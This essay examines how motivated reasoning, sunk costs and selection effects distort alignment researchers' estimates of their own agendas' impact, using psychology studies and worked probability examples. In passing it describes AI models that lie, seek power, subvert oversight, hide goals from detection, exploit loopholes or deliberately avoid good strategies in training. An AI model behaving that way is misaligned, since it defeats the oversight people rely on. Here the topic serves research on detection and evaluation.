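# How motivated reasoning and sunk costs affect alignment researchers' judgments of their own agendas

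## What researchers judge when they judge their own alignment agenda

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, or to detect when they do not. People do it because current training methods may produce systems whose goals differ from the intended ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call such goals misaligned in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, and give as examples goals that involve subverting human oversight or gaining power. Researchers disagree about how likely this outcome is. Those who take it seriously have to decide which work would make it less likely, and many of them are judging work they have already chosen, often enjoy, and in some cases have built a career on. How much motivated reasoning and sunk costs distort these judgments is an open question, and the evidence is scattered across psychology, studies of scientists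 and the field's own short history.

Alignment researchers usually commit to an agenda, a connected programme of research pursued for years. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, sorted a year's public work into about 70 agendas. The boundaries are loose because, according to the review's *Methodology* page, an agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The reviewers also keep a list, headed "Graveyard", of agendas they know to be inactive.

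### Interpretability and its theory of change

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, is one of the better-known agendas. A modern model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can simply read off from them why the model gives one answer and not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes how researchers there and elsewhere have tried to change this. They first found single units in image models that responded to cars or wheels. In language models, most units turned out to mix many unrelated concepts, until a technique called a sparse autoencoder let researchers separate the mixtures into cleaner "features", more than 30 million of them in one commercial model. Later they began tracing circuits, which are groups of features that trigger one another. For example, when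 a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

None of that makes anyone safer by itself. The agenda also needs a theory of change, the chain of steps by which its researchers expect the work to lead to a good outcome. Amodei's theory is roughly that researchers will learn to find most of what matters inside a model and use this knowledge to build a checkup, which he compares to a brain scan, that is very likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would then scan a model, train it further to fix any problems they find, and scan it again. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

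This route is direct because it uses the result itself to make AI safer. An indirect route works through training people, building a field or informing others, and interpretability has several. Amodei argues that the opacity of models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of dangerous tendencies, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with them, so a scan that caught a model behaving dangerously could matter well beyond that model. Arb Research and Google DeepMind's interpretability team both list better feedback to other safety researchers among the hoped-for benefits. Indirect routes can be good reasons to do a piece of work, but a researcher whose direct route has closed can nearly always point to an indirect one, since almost any project trains somebody.

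### Truth, scientific merit and risk reduction

Researchers can ask three questions about the Dallas circuit. The first is whether it exists, meaning whether the model really gets to Austin by way of Texas. A researcher can test this by damping the Texas feature and checking whether the answer changes, and a sceptical colleague can repeat the test. The second is whether finding the circuit was good science, which depends on whether the finding was new, whether the method carries over to other cases, and whether it gave other people something to build on. Peers settle that imperfectly, over months or years. The third is whether finding the circuit makes a disaster caused by AI any less likely. An answer to the third question is an impact claim, a statement about how much an agenda reduces risk, with or without a number.

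Researchers easily confuse whether a result is good science with whether it reduces risk, and the answers often differ. Amodei admires the work on features and circuits, but he writes that this progress, "while scientifically impressive, doesn't directly answer" how to reduce the risks, and he asks what anyone would do with a complete map of a model's concepts. A correct and elegant result doesn't reduce risk if nobody can turn it into a tool, or if the tool stops working on more capable systems. Conversely, a dull negative result that no journal wants to publish may reduce risk by keeping ten people from pursuing an approach that doesn't work.

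*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper, proposes that the field judge its research by what the explanations enable people to do, as well as by how well they explain models. The proposal would be unnecessary if good explanations were reliably useful. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems, although its author used to believe that it was. A reader can accept every circuit Amodei describes and still agree with the essay, because people who agree about the science can disagree about its impact.

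### Why experience teaches little about impact

Years in the field may let a researcher judge intuitively which work matters, as experience does in some trades. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such intuition can be trusted in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, and Klein had studied people in whom it worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed that skilled intuition requires a regular environment with stable links between cues and outcomes, prolonged practice in that environment, and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but stock-picking and long-range political forecasting do not. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, reports a clear consensus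 that decision-making expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

Alignment research is not a very regular environment. Gavin Leech wrote in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. The models change too, so a sign of promise in one generation may mean nothing in the next. An environment can be uncertain and still regular. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because good play improves the odds, even though any single hand can lose. But poker players can learn which hands are good bets, whereas nobody has a record of past alignment agendas, scored by how much risk each one removed, that would help researchers learn which agendas are good bets.

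Alignment researchers get more practice judging experiments than judging agendas. An interpretability researcher may run hundreds of experiments in four years and become very good at guessing which ones will work, but in that time she takes only one agenda part of the way along its theory of change. She will perhaps work on a handful of agendas in her whole career, which is too few to learn which kind succeeds.

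The worst problem is the lack of clear feedback. The harm researchers are trying to prevent lies in the future and often involves systems that do not exist yet. If no disaster comes, a researcher cannot tell whether her work prevented it, whether somebody else's did, or whether none was coming. Observing present models does not settle the matter either. Amodei points out that outward behaviour is an unreliable test for deceit, because the behaviour may itself be deceptive.

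Researchers get around part of this with proxy tasks, which they use to measure progress on current models towards a goal they cannot yet test. In an exercise that Amodei describes, a red team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. This gives clear feedback on whether the tools can help find a planted flaw. Someone still has to judge how far that success carries over to a flaw that nobody planted, in a much more capable model that may be hiding it.

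Other feedback arrives promptly but may mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which people tend to learn the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which made his own predictions come true. The founder of an agenda can end up in a milder version of his position. If she persuades funders and students that her agenda matters, it attracts money and talent, produces more papers, and looks increasingly important, though little of this is evidence about risk.

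Alignment researchers' expertise is probably uneven. Kahneman and Klein call such expertise fractionated and think it is the normal case. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced. Likewise, an alignment researcher may be excellent at judging whether an experiment is sound but no better than an informed outsider at judging how it will affect risk. She is unlikely to notice the difference. On Kahneman and Klein's account, confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, whatever its quality, and a tidy theory of change is very coherent. They also describe how people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. A researcher who asks herself whether her work will reduce risk may instead answer whether it is good work, which is easier for her to judge.

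Impact claims can still have some value. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a researcher can instead reason explicitly, arguing for each step. But explicit reasoning needs inputs, and where data are missing, researchers must still rely on intuition to supply them.

### What can bend the judgment

When the evidence is this thin, other factors can decide a researcher's judgment. Motivated reasoning means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. A researcher who hopes her method works may search a failed replication for mistakes but accept a successful one with little scrutiny. Confirmation bias means favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Pessimists can show it as clearly as enthusiasts, for example by reading every new result as further proof that alignment is hopeless, even if they wish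 it weren't.

A sunk cost is time, money or effort already spent that no choice can recover. A researcher who has worked on an agenda for four years can't get those years back by staying or leaving, so they are not in themselves a reason to do either. Escalation of commitment means investing further in a course of action after bad news about it, when its prospects don't justify the investment. Doubling a team after a disappointing result counts as escalation only if the agenda's prospects don't justify the larger team.

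Identity-protective cognition means assessing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group or one's self-image. If a researcher is known among colleagues for interpretability work and most of their friends do it too, a finding against interpretability puts their standing and self-image at stake, as well as a hypothesis.

### A chain with numbers on it

Many theories of change stay informal, which makes it hard to see where a distortion could get in. Buhl and colleagues are much more explicit. Their agenda is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges, and the designers try to arrange the rewards so that honesty is the winning strategy. The argument that a system trained this way is safe comes down to four claims:

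1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

All four claims have to hold, and Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument on this basis. For instance, they do not know how to make sure that a system in training is not deliberately avoiding good strategies. The claims concern only the safety of one system in one setting, so a theory of change for the whole agenda would need further steps, such as a developer deciding to train its systems this way.

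Now consider an invented researcher, four years into an agenda that aims to detect hidden goals inside AI models. Her theory of change also has four steps, and she gives each a probability on the assumption that the steps before it have succeeded:

| Step | Her probability |
|---|---|
| The method reliably finds hidden goals in present models | 0.6 |
| It goes on working in much more capable models | 0.5 |
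| The leading developers run it before they release a model | 0.5 |
| It catches a dangerous model in time, and the developer acts on the warning | 0.4 |

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

The result is 6 per cent, which covers only the direct route and leaves out the students she has trained and anything other researchers have learned from her. It also treats every step as necessary, so it would be too low if one could be bypassed.

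Each of the four numbers is a judgment based on little data. The 0.6 has the most data behind it, since she can test her method on models in which colleagues have planted a goal. The 0.5 for more capable models rests on a trend across a few generations and her own sense of whether it will last. Her estimate for adoption rests on conversations with people at the companies, and she has hardly any evidence for the last step. If a colleague thought any one of these numbers should be 0.1 lower, neither of them could prove the other wrong. Because the numbers are multiplied together, small errors in the same direction produce a much larger error in the product.

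## Why a chosen agenda can be overrated without any bias

The four probabilities in that example could all be too high even if the researcher didn't want them to be high. She chose the agenda she is judging, and people don't choose agendas at random. An interpretability researcher is almost by definition someone who once rated interpretability higher than most of her colleagues did.

Hahn and Harris (2014) compare how psychologists and statisticians use the word "bias". Psychologists usually call a judgment biased when the person reasoned badly in some systematic way, while statisticians call an estimate biased when it would miss in one direction on average, whatever the cause. Ratings of chosen agendas can be biased upwards in the statistical sense even if nobody reasoned badly.

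### Who joins and who writes

A cryptocurrency trader once remarked that most start-ups entering the business make sense only if bitcoin has at least a good chance of rising more than fivefold. Suppose everyone estimates bitcoin's future honestly, with some estimates too high and some too low. The people with low estimates don't found these companies, so anyone who asks the founders about bitcoin hears from optimists. The pessimists work on other things and have little reason to write about bitcoin.

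The same sorting happens with alignment agendas, and a small model can illustrate roughly how large the effect is. In the model, five agendas are each truly worth 10 on some scale of risk removed, and a hundred newcomers estimate the value of all five. Their estimates are right on average but noisy, with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds fall between 6 and 14. Each newcomer joins the agenda she rates highest, so roughly 20 people join each one.

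| Who rates an agenda | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Its 20 members | 14.7 |
| The 80 people who joined another agenda | 8.8 |
| All 100 newcomers | 10 |

The members rate their agenda nearly six points higher than everyone else does, although everyone judged it with equal care. If each member also writes about the agenda four times as often as each non-member, members produce half of what is published about it, and the average published rating is about 11.7.

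A funder who notices this can't fix the problem by asking only people who turned the agenda down, because their average of 8.8 is too low for the same reason that the members' average is too high. To get back to 10, she would have to ask everyone who seriously considered the agenda, whether or not they took it up.

The model assumes that the newcomers' errors are independent, which is optimistic. If all hundred have read the same persuasive essay, too many of them will join one agenda, and even the people outside it will overrate it. They have also all chosen to work on alignment, so they probably think AI is more dangerous than do people who looked at the arguments and went into another field. This hardly affects a comparison between two agendas, but it does affect a claim about how much risk either of them removes, since there is more to remove if the danger is large.

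### The optimizer's curse

The members' 14.7 is a case of what Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described for decisions in general: the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. An agenda can come top because it is good or because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable. Choosing the top one selects for both. In the model all five agendas are equally good, so the error is the whole of the difference. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

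10 + 1.163 × 4 ≈ 14.7

The expected overestimate grows with the number of options a person considers. With three equally good options it is 0.85 standard deviations, and with thirty it is about two, which on this scale would put the estimate for the winning option at 18.

Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, because the best option is then chosen more often. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and when it equals three, the overestimate is only 0.07. So the curse is strongest when the options differ little compared with the noise in the estimates. Nobody knows how much alignment agendas really differ, but the noise in estimates of their value is certainly large.

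Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with what one would have expected of such options beforehand. Statisticians call this shrinkage, since it pulls each estimate towards the average. Suppose now that agendas do differ, with true values that average 10 and have a standard deviation of 3. The estimates still have an error of 4. The weight an estimate deserves is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance:

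3² / (3² + 4²) = 9 / 25 = 0.36

An agenda estimated at 15 is five points above average, and only 0.36 of those five points should survive:

10 + 0.36 × 5 = 11.8

If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change which agenda ranks first. A researcher who shrinks her estimates would join the same agenda but expect less from it. The lower estimate matters when she compares the agenda with a job whose value she knows well, or tells a funder how much her work will reduce risk.

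If some estimates are noisier than others, correcting them can change the ranking. A rival agenda might score only 14, but on better evidence, with an error of 2. Its weight is then 9/13, or about 0.69, and its corrected value is 12.8, which is higher than the first agenda's 11.8. Uncorrected estimates therefore favour agendas that people know little about. This is a concern for anyone choosing between a mature agenda whose failures are on record and an exciting one that is eight months old.

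It is hard to find the right average and spread to use for shrinkage. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, evaluated a version of the method at Meta and found that it reduced bias better than existing methods. But Meta measures the outcomes of its experiments, while alignment has no scored record of past agendas, so the average of 10 and standard deviation of 3 are themselves judgments. An enthusiast who thinks agendas vary more, with a standard deviation of 6, would shrink the same estimate of 15 only to 13.5. The correction can be no more objective than these numbers, but it is still worth making, especially when researchers think their own agenda is exceptional.

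Shrinkage also doesn't remove the gap between members and everyone else. If all hundred newcomers in the first model applied the 0.36 correction, members would rate their own agenda at 11.7 on average and non-members would rate it at 9.6. Each of them would be reasoning correctly from what she had seen. The gap ought to narrow once they compare notes, because a member who learns that 80 equally well-informed people rated her agenda lower has learnt something about it. If years of frank discussion leave the gap as wide as it was, sorting is no longer much of an explanation. (It may still be part of one. A researcher can't easily hand over everything she has picked up in four years at the bench.)

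The curse also means that people who take the highest estimate at face value will on average be disappointed later. Smith and Winkler call this postdecision surprise. So if an outsider carefully reviews a group's estimate of its own impact and arrives at a lower number, that doesn't show the group was engaged in wishful thinking. She would also arrive at lower numbers for honest groups that chose their projects from a list of noisy estimates.

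### When the favourite is also the best

Many researchers believe that the agenda they most enjoy is also the one that reduces risk most. If there are 20 agendas and enjoyment is unrelated to impact, a researcher's favourite will also be the best 5 per cent of the time. People who write about choosing between good causes call this coincidence suspicious convergence, because wishful thinking would produce the belief far more often than that.

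Enjoyment and impact are surely related to some degree. Researchers often find a problem interesting because they think it matters, and a problem that matters may attract better colleagues and so become more fun. The chance that a researcher's favourite agenda is the best of the 20 is therefore higher than 5 per cent. Suppose the agendas' true values again average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and enjoyment correlates with value at 0.5, which is a strong correlation by the standards of social science. Her favourite would then be worth 12.8 on average, while the best of the 20 would be worth about 15.6. A correlation of this size makes it quite believable that her favourite is a good agenda, but gives much less support to the claim that it is the best.

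Enjoyment also affects how well people work. A researcher who is bored by a more important problem may contribute nothing to it, so she could reduce risk most by working on the agenda she enjoys. But that depends on her own interests, so she shouldn't use it to tell a student or a funder that the agenda deserves priority.

Continuing to favor the same agenda is more suspect when the reasons for favoring it have changed. Suppose a researcher joined an agenda because she expected it to yield a safety tool within 15 years, and then became convinced that dangerous systems will arrive in three. She concludes that her agenda is still the best one because it trains people who can work on other things. That benefit may well be real, but if training is now the point, she should ask which agenda trains people best. It would be quite a coincidence if that were the one she had chosen for its tool. People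 in her position tend to stop looking once they have found some benefit under the new standard, without comparing their agenda with others.

None of this proves that she is fooling herself. She might have made the comparison years ago, or the agenda might be good on both counts. Knowing the order of events would help. Suppose some people chose an agenda for its elegance and only later began to care about risk, while others cared about risk first and then compared agendas. If the first group rates the agenda as more important than the second does, something other than its merits is probably influencing the ratings in one of the groups.

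### Motive or different priors

An observer who doesn't know what people believed beforehand may be unable to tell whether someone's reasoning is motivated, because a person who started with different beliefs can reach the same conclusions without any bias. *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (Little, 2025) treats this problem formally, and *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) builds on it.

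The mathematics is short. In an earlier draft, Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, models a motivated person as someone who trades accuracy against the pleasure of believing. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence supports for some possibility, and let *v* be how much she likes believing in it. Her belief is then proportional to

*q* × *e*^*v*

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, makes a belief proportional to

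prior probability × probability of the evidence if the possibility is true

Both formulas multiply a starting probability by a factor, so wanting something to be true has the same effect on belief as a piece of evidence for it.

Suppose the public evidence gives an agenda a 20 per cent chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. One researcher badly wants it to work, and this multiplies her odds by 4, raising her estimate to 50 per cent. Her colleague doesn't care either way, but he has spent a summer on unpublished experiments whose results justify multiplying the odds by 4, so his estimate is also 50 per cent. Then a test goes badly, and both correctly halve their odds, which lowers their estimates to 33 per cent. A bystander can't tell from this response which of them had the motive, because both updated sensibly and by the same amount.

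A researcher can treat evidence unevenly without being biased, for example by looking for mistakes only when a replication fails. Suppose many earlier trials have made her 90 per cent sure that her method works. Suppose also that replications of a working method fail 30 per cent of the time because somebody makes an error, and that replications of a useless method always fail. After one failure, she should still be 73 per cent sure that the method works and that the replication was therefore at fault, so it is reasonable for her to look for the mistake. An outsider who began at 50 per cent should now be 23 per cent sure that the method works, and will probably find her behaviour frustrating.

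Asking people for their beliefs in advance helps detect bias, but it isn't enough. Little and Nunnari point out that an observer who knows someone's belief before and after a piece of news must also know what the news should have meant to that person. For example, someone who thinks a replication team is careless should change their belief less in response to its results than someone who trusts the team.

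To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change people's motives without changing their information. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree on this, but argues that earlier studies didn't do it cleanly. The simplest way is to assign the motive at random. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which a sham personality test randomly assigned Americans to "Team Spain" or "Team Greece" before they judged statements about the two countries. Random assignment should have left the two teams equally knowledgeable about Spain, so a difference in their judgments had to come from the team they were on.

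Another approach asks people to judge something after giving them news that would tell a Bayesian nothing about it. In Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people first answer a question with a number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells them either that the real answer is higher or that it is lower. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message should change how much they trust the source. If they trust it more when the message is welcome, their prior beliefs can't be the reason.

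Little and Nunnari wanted a test that works with ordinary arguments, so they varied the order in which people received information. The order makes no difference to a Bayesian, who reaches the same belief from the same evidence. If learning which side she is on before reading the arguments moves someone's final view more than learning it afterwards, then knowing her side has probably changed how she read them. Order can also matter for other reasons, such as people remembering the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so the experimenters always put the information about sides first or last. They found no such effect when the sides were political parties, but a clear one when people had to argue a case.

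This design would carry over to alignment fairly easily. A training programme could ask its new fellows to rate two agendas, assign each fellow to one at random, and give everyone the same folder of results to read. Half would learn their assignment before reading and half afterwards. Because nobody chose an agenda, neither self-selection nor the optimizer's curse could explain a difference between the groups. If the fellows who knew their assignment in advance judged their agenda more favourably, the likeliest explanation would be that wanting to like it affected how they read the results. The test would provide little evidence about researchers who have spent ten years on an agenda, because their motive is presumably much stronger and they can't be randomly assigned.

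An individual researcher can run a cruder check by writing down how far a failed replication would lower her estimate, then comparing that with how far she lowers it when one fails. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) made a similar comparison between two groups. They told one group a fact and asked for their views, and asked the other what their views would be if the same fact were true. People claimed to be more open-minded about the hypothetical fact than the other group was about the real one. If the researcher lowers her estimate by less than she predicted, she may only be bad at predicting her own reactions, or the real failure may have come with details she hadn't imagined, but she would at least have to say which details.

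No such test is available for most existing claims about particular people. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still treats it as an open question how far, if at all, the biases psychologists measure come from motivation. Someone who says a colleague defends her agenda because her career depends on it may be right, but the colleague's high opinion of the agenda is poor evidence for the claim.

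### Motive and truth

Even if we knew that a researcher believes in her agenda because she wants it to work, the agenda might still be as good as she says. Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

A researcher's motive to praise her own agenda affects how strong her praise is as evidence. Suppose she would call the agenda valuable 90 per cent of the time if it were valuable and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't. Her endorsement then has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and should raise a listener's credence that the agenda is valuable from 20 per cent to 22 per cent. A disinterested colleague might endorse the agenda 60 per cent of the time if it were valuable and 20 per cent if it weren't. His endorsement has a Bayes factor of 3 and should raise the same listener's credence from 20 per cent to 43 per cent. Her motive makes her praise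 very weak evidence for the agenda, but the praise gives the listener no reason to go below 20 per cent.

Her motive matters less the more other people can check her arguments. A critic who doubts the Dallas circuit can test it himself, and then it doesn't matter what its discoverer hoped to find, though he should still wonder about experiments that nobody wrote up. He can't test a claim that developers will act on a warning from a tool that doesn't exist yet. He has to rely mostly on her judgment for that, so her motive matters more. His own motive matters too if he has built his reputation on saying that such tools won't work.

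By the same arithmetic, listeners should give unusual weight to what people say against their own interest. Suppose the researcher with the strong motive would say her agenda is *not* valuable 10 per cent of the time if it were valuable and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. If she says this, the listener should lower the probability that the agenda is valuable from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

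## How wanting an answer changes an impact estimate

A researcher who wants to believe that her agenda matters still needs reasons to believe it. Kunda's influential paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) argues that people who want a particular conclusion try to construct a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine what they find into new theories. Because everything they find may be true, they don't notice that the search is one-sided.

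Much of Kunda's evidence for the limit comes from experiments in which people shifted their views only a little. People who had just endorsed a law restricting free speech opposed it less than a control group did, but they still opposed it. In another study, introverts and extraverts learnt either that introversion was good for them or that extraversion was. Both groups came to see themselves as having more of the favoured trait, but the extraverts still saw themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

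On Kunda's account, people's wishes should influence their judgment most where a reasonable-looking case is easy to build. People are more inclined to rate themselves above average on vague traits than on well-defined ones, and less inclined when an experimenter defines the trait. The claim "this agenda will reduce risk" is similarly vague. Wanting a circuit to matter should therefore distort a researcher's judgment more than wanting it to exist.

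Kunda also separates wanting to be right from wanting a particular answer. People who mainly want to be right tend to think harder and make fewer of the standard errors, but a person can easily have both motives. In one experiment, participants watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better. Kunda suggests that participants looked harder because they wanted to know what their date was like, and that wanting a nice date biased their impressions. An alignment researcher is often in this position, since she may care more than anyone about knowing whether her method works and also badly want it to work.

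The invented researcher who is trying to detect hidden goals in AI models can show where the tilt gets in. Her four probabilities multiply to 6 per cent. Now a former colleague publishes a critique of the second one, her 0.5 that the method will go on working in much more capable models. He argues that goals planted by researchers are easier to find than goals that arise by themselves, and that more capable models will be better at hiding them. He thinks the number should be 0.2, which would reduce the whole chain to

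0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.024

or 2.4 per cent.

### Choosing what to read

She first has to decide whether to open it. Psychologists study such decisions by asking people for a view and then offering them a list of articles, typically half for that view and half against. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies of this kind with just under 8,000 participants, most of them students. People preferred agreeable material by 0.36 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect. Hart and colleagues convert such differences to odds ratios through the relation

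ln(odds ratio) = 1.81 × 0.36 ≈ 0.65

so the odds ratio is about 1.92. Someone choosing between one article on each side would pick the agreeable one about 66 per cent of the time. Dolores Albarracín, one of the study's authors, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that it was good news that people seek out the other side close to one time in three.

The average conceals a good deal of variation. The odds ratios below come from the same conversion.

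| Condition | Preference for agreeable material (standard deviations) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 1.92 |
| High commitment to the view | 0.43 | 2.2 |
| Low commitment to the view | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Issue tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| Issue not tied to the person's values | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Opposing material more useful for the task | −0.39 | 0.5 |

The two figures for commitment come only from studies in which commitment varied. Hart and colleagues counted people as highly committed if, among other things, they had freely put a lot of time or effort into something or had defended a view to an audience. The researcher's four years of work and many papers would surely qualify. Confidence had the opposite effect. People who were unsure of their view avoided opposing material more than confident people did. If the researcher privately doubts her second step,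 she is more likely to leave the critique unread.

More encouragingly, the last row shows that when people needed the opposing arguments, for example to prepare for a debate, they preferred them by about two to one, though this estimate rests on only 11 groups of participants. A researcher who has to answer the critique at a group meeting will read it, though she may do so only to find out what is wrong with it.

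### Weighing an unwelcome argument

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, on how people judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They took the arguments from campaign groups and political parties and edited them to a similar length and complexity. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to others.

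Students who felt strongly about the issue, or knew a lot about politics, still generally rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. Those with weak views or little knowledge showed much less of this bias, and often none. Taber and Lodge also secretly timed the students. The average student spent only a second or two longer on an unwelcome argument than on a welcome one, but the knowledgeable and the strongly committed spent 25 to 50 per cent longer. In the second experiment, students wrote down what they had been thinking. Unwelcome arguments prompted far more thoughts than welcome ones, and almost all of these thoughts were attacks.

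Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a similar pattern in two earlier experiments. People spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker.

So the researcher may well study the critique more closely than anything else she reads that month. She notices that its main experiment used a small model, that the critic misdescribed one of her results, and that he extrapolates from three data points. All these objections may be correct. But her own estimate of 0.5 rests on a trend across a few generations of models, and she hasn't gone back to count how many data points that trend has.

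Knowledge gave Taber and Lodge's students more arguments for defending their existing views, which is discouraging for a field made up of experts. Seth Herd, a former neuroscience researcher who moved to alignment in 2022, reviewed the later evidence in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026). Herd reports that claims that expertise makes bias worse, such as Dan Kahan's about numeracy, have not replicated, but that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias either. Herd estimates that bias typically shifts ratings of evidence by 8 to 16 per cent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, and by 30 to 40 per cent among the most committed and knowledgeable of Taber and Lodge's students.

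Wanting a claim to be false can even make people reason better. The evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an odd number and an even number, and the solver must choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The even number is one of the right choices, because a vowel behind it would refute the rule. Herd cites a meta-analysis of 228 experiments in which only about a quarter of people chose it.

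In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to test rules they had reason to care about. Some rules implied that the person testing them might die early, and others expressed an unflattering stereotype about that person's group. By Herd's account, about 50 per cent of people looked properly for disconfirming evidence when they wanted to find it, compared with about 15 per cent otherwise. Many people evidently could test the rule properly but did so only when they disliked what it implied.

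The researcher's agenda contains a rule of this kind: if a model has a hidden goal, her method will flag it. Examining flagged models can reveal false alarms but not hidden goals that the method missed. To test the rule, she has to take models her method passed as clean and search them for hidden goals by some other means. Her critic will think of this test at once. She is just as capable of thinking of it but has less reason to look for an experiment that could prove her wrong.

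### Telling wishes from expectations

The students who liked gun control presumably also believed that it worked, so Little's result that different priors can have the same effect as a motive applies to them too. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that a carefully considered view may deserve more trust than a new argument, especially one from a political opponent.

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of Preferences and Priors*, tried to measure wishes and expectations separately. They asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies and compared the ratings with a baseline from before people knew the results. According to Herd, people rated the methods much lower when the results went against their politics and beliefs. Celniker and Ditto also measured prior beliefs and found that preferences and prior beliefs each had an effect. This is better evidence for motive than a difference in ratings alone,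 but it depends on how well people report their prior beliefs. Any part of a belief that the questionnaire misses can look like a preference in the analysis.

Random assignment avoids that problem. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Misinformation Judgments*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) placed people on national teams at random, much as in the experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece. Herd describes the effects as small but highly significant, even though few people can care much about a team they joined minutes earlier.

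Herd also counts Dawson's experiment as evidence for motive. It is slightly weaker evidence than the team experiment, because someone who feels perfectly healthy has reason to doubt a rule that predicts her early death. Herd thinks that motive probably accounts for a good fraction of the bias in such studies but not all of it, and that the direct evidence is still limited, which seems about right. A researcher deciding how far to trust her own estimate doesn't need to know exactly how much of the bias comes from motive, because reading a critique unfairly distorts her estimate whether she does it out of hope or habit.

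### What she remembers

A few months later she no longer has the critique in front of her, so her estimate depends partly on what she recalls. Kunda describes experiments in which students came to see either introversion or extraversion as desirable and then recalled episodes from their own lives. Those who valued introversion recalled more introverted episodes and tended to mention them first. In a related study, such students also recalled them faster. People who were told that caffeine was bad for their health reported having consumed it less often than people who were told it was good for them.

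The students' memories may all have been accurate. A person with enough episodes to choose from can support quite different pictures of herself without inventing anything, and a researcher with four years of experiments can do the same for her method. When she asks herself whether it carries over to new models, she may recall the two times it did so very well before the five times it needed months of adjustment.

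Selective memory seems to bias people less than selective reading does. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put the memory advantage for agreeable information at 0.23 standard deviations, but flaws in the older studies inflated that figure. Herd found results ranging from about 10 per cent better memory for agreeable material to no difference, and in some studies people remembered the opposing material better. Most of these studies tested recall with cues, and what people recall that way may differ from what comes to mind unprompted.

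Remembering the other side's arguments doesn't guarantee fairness, though. Herd suspects that people sometimes remember the most irritating counterarguments and forget the best ones. The researcher may be able to recite the sentence in which her critic misdescribed her result, because it still annoys her, but barely remember his stronger point about planted goals.

### When to stop thinking

Her estimate also depends on when she stops thinking about the critique. Kunda discusses a theory, associated with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, in which people with different goals follow much the same line of thought but "freeze" it at different points. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it motivated stopping when people stop because they have reached a conclusion they like, and motivated continuation when they keep looking because they haven't.

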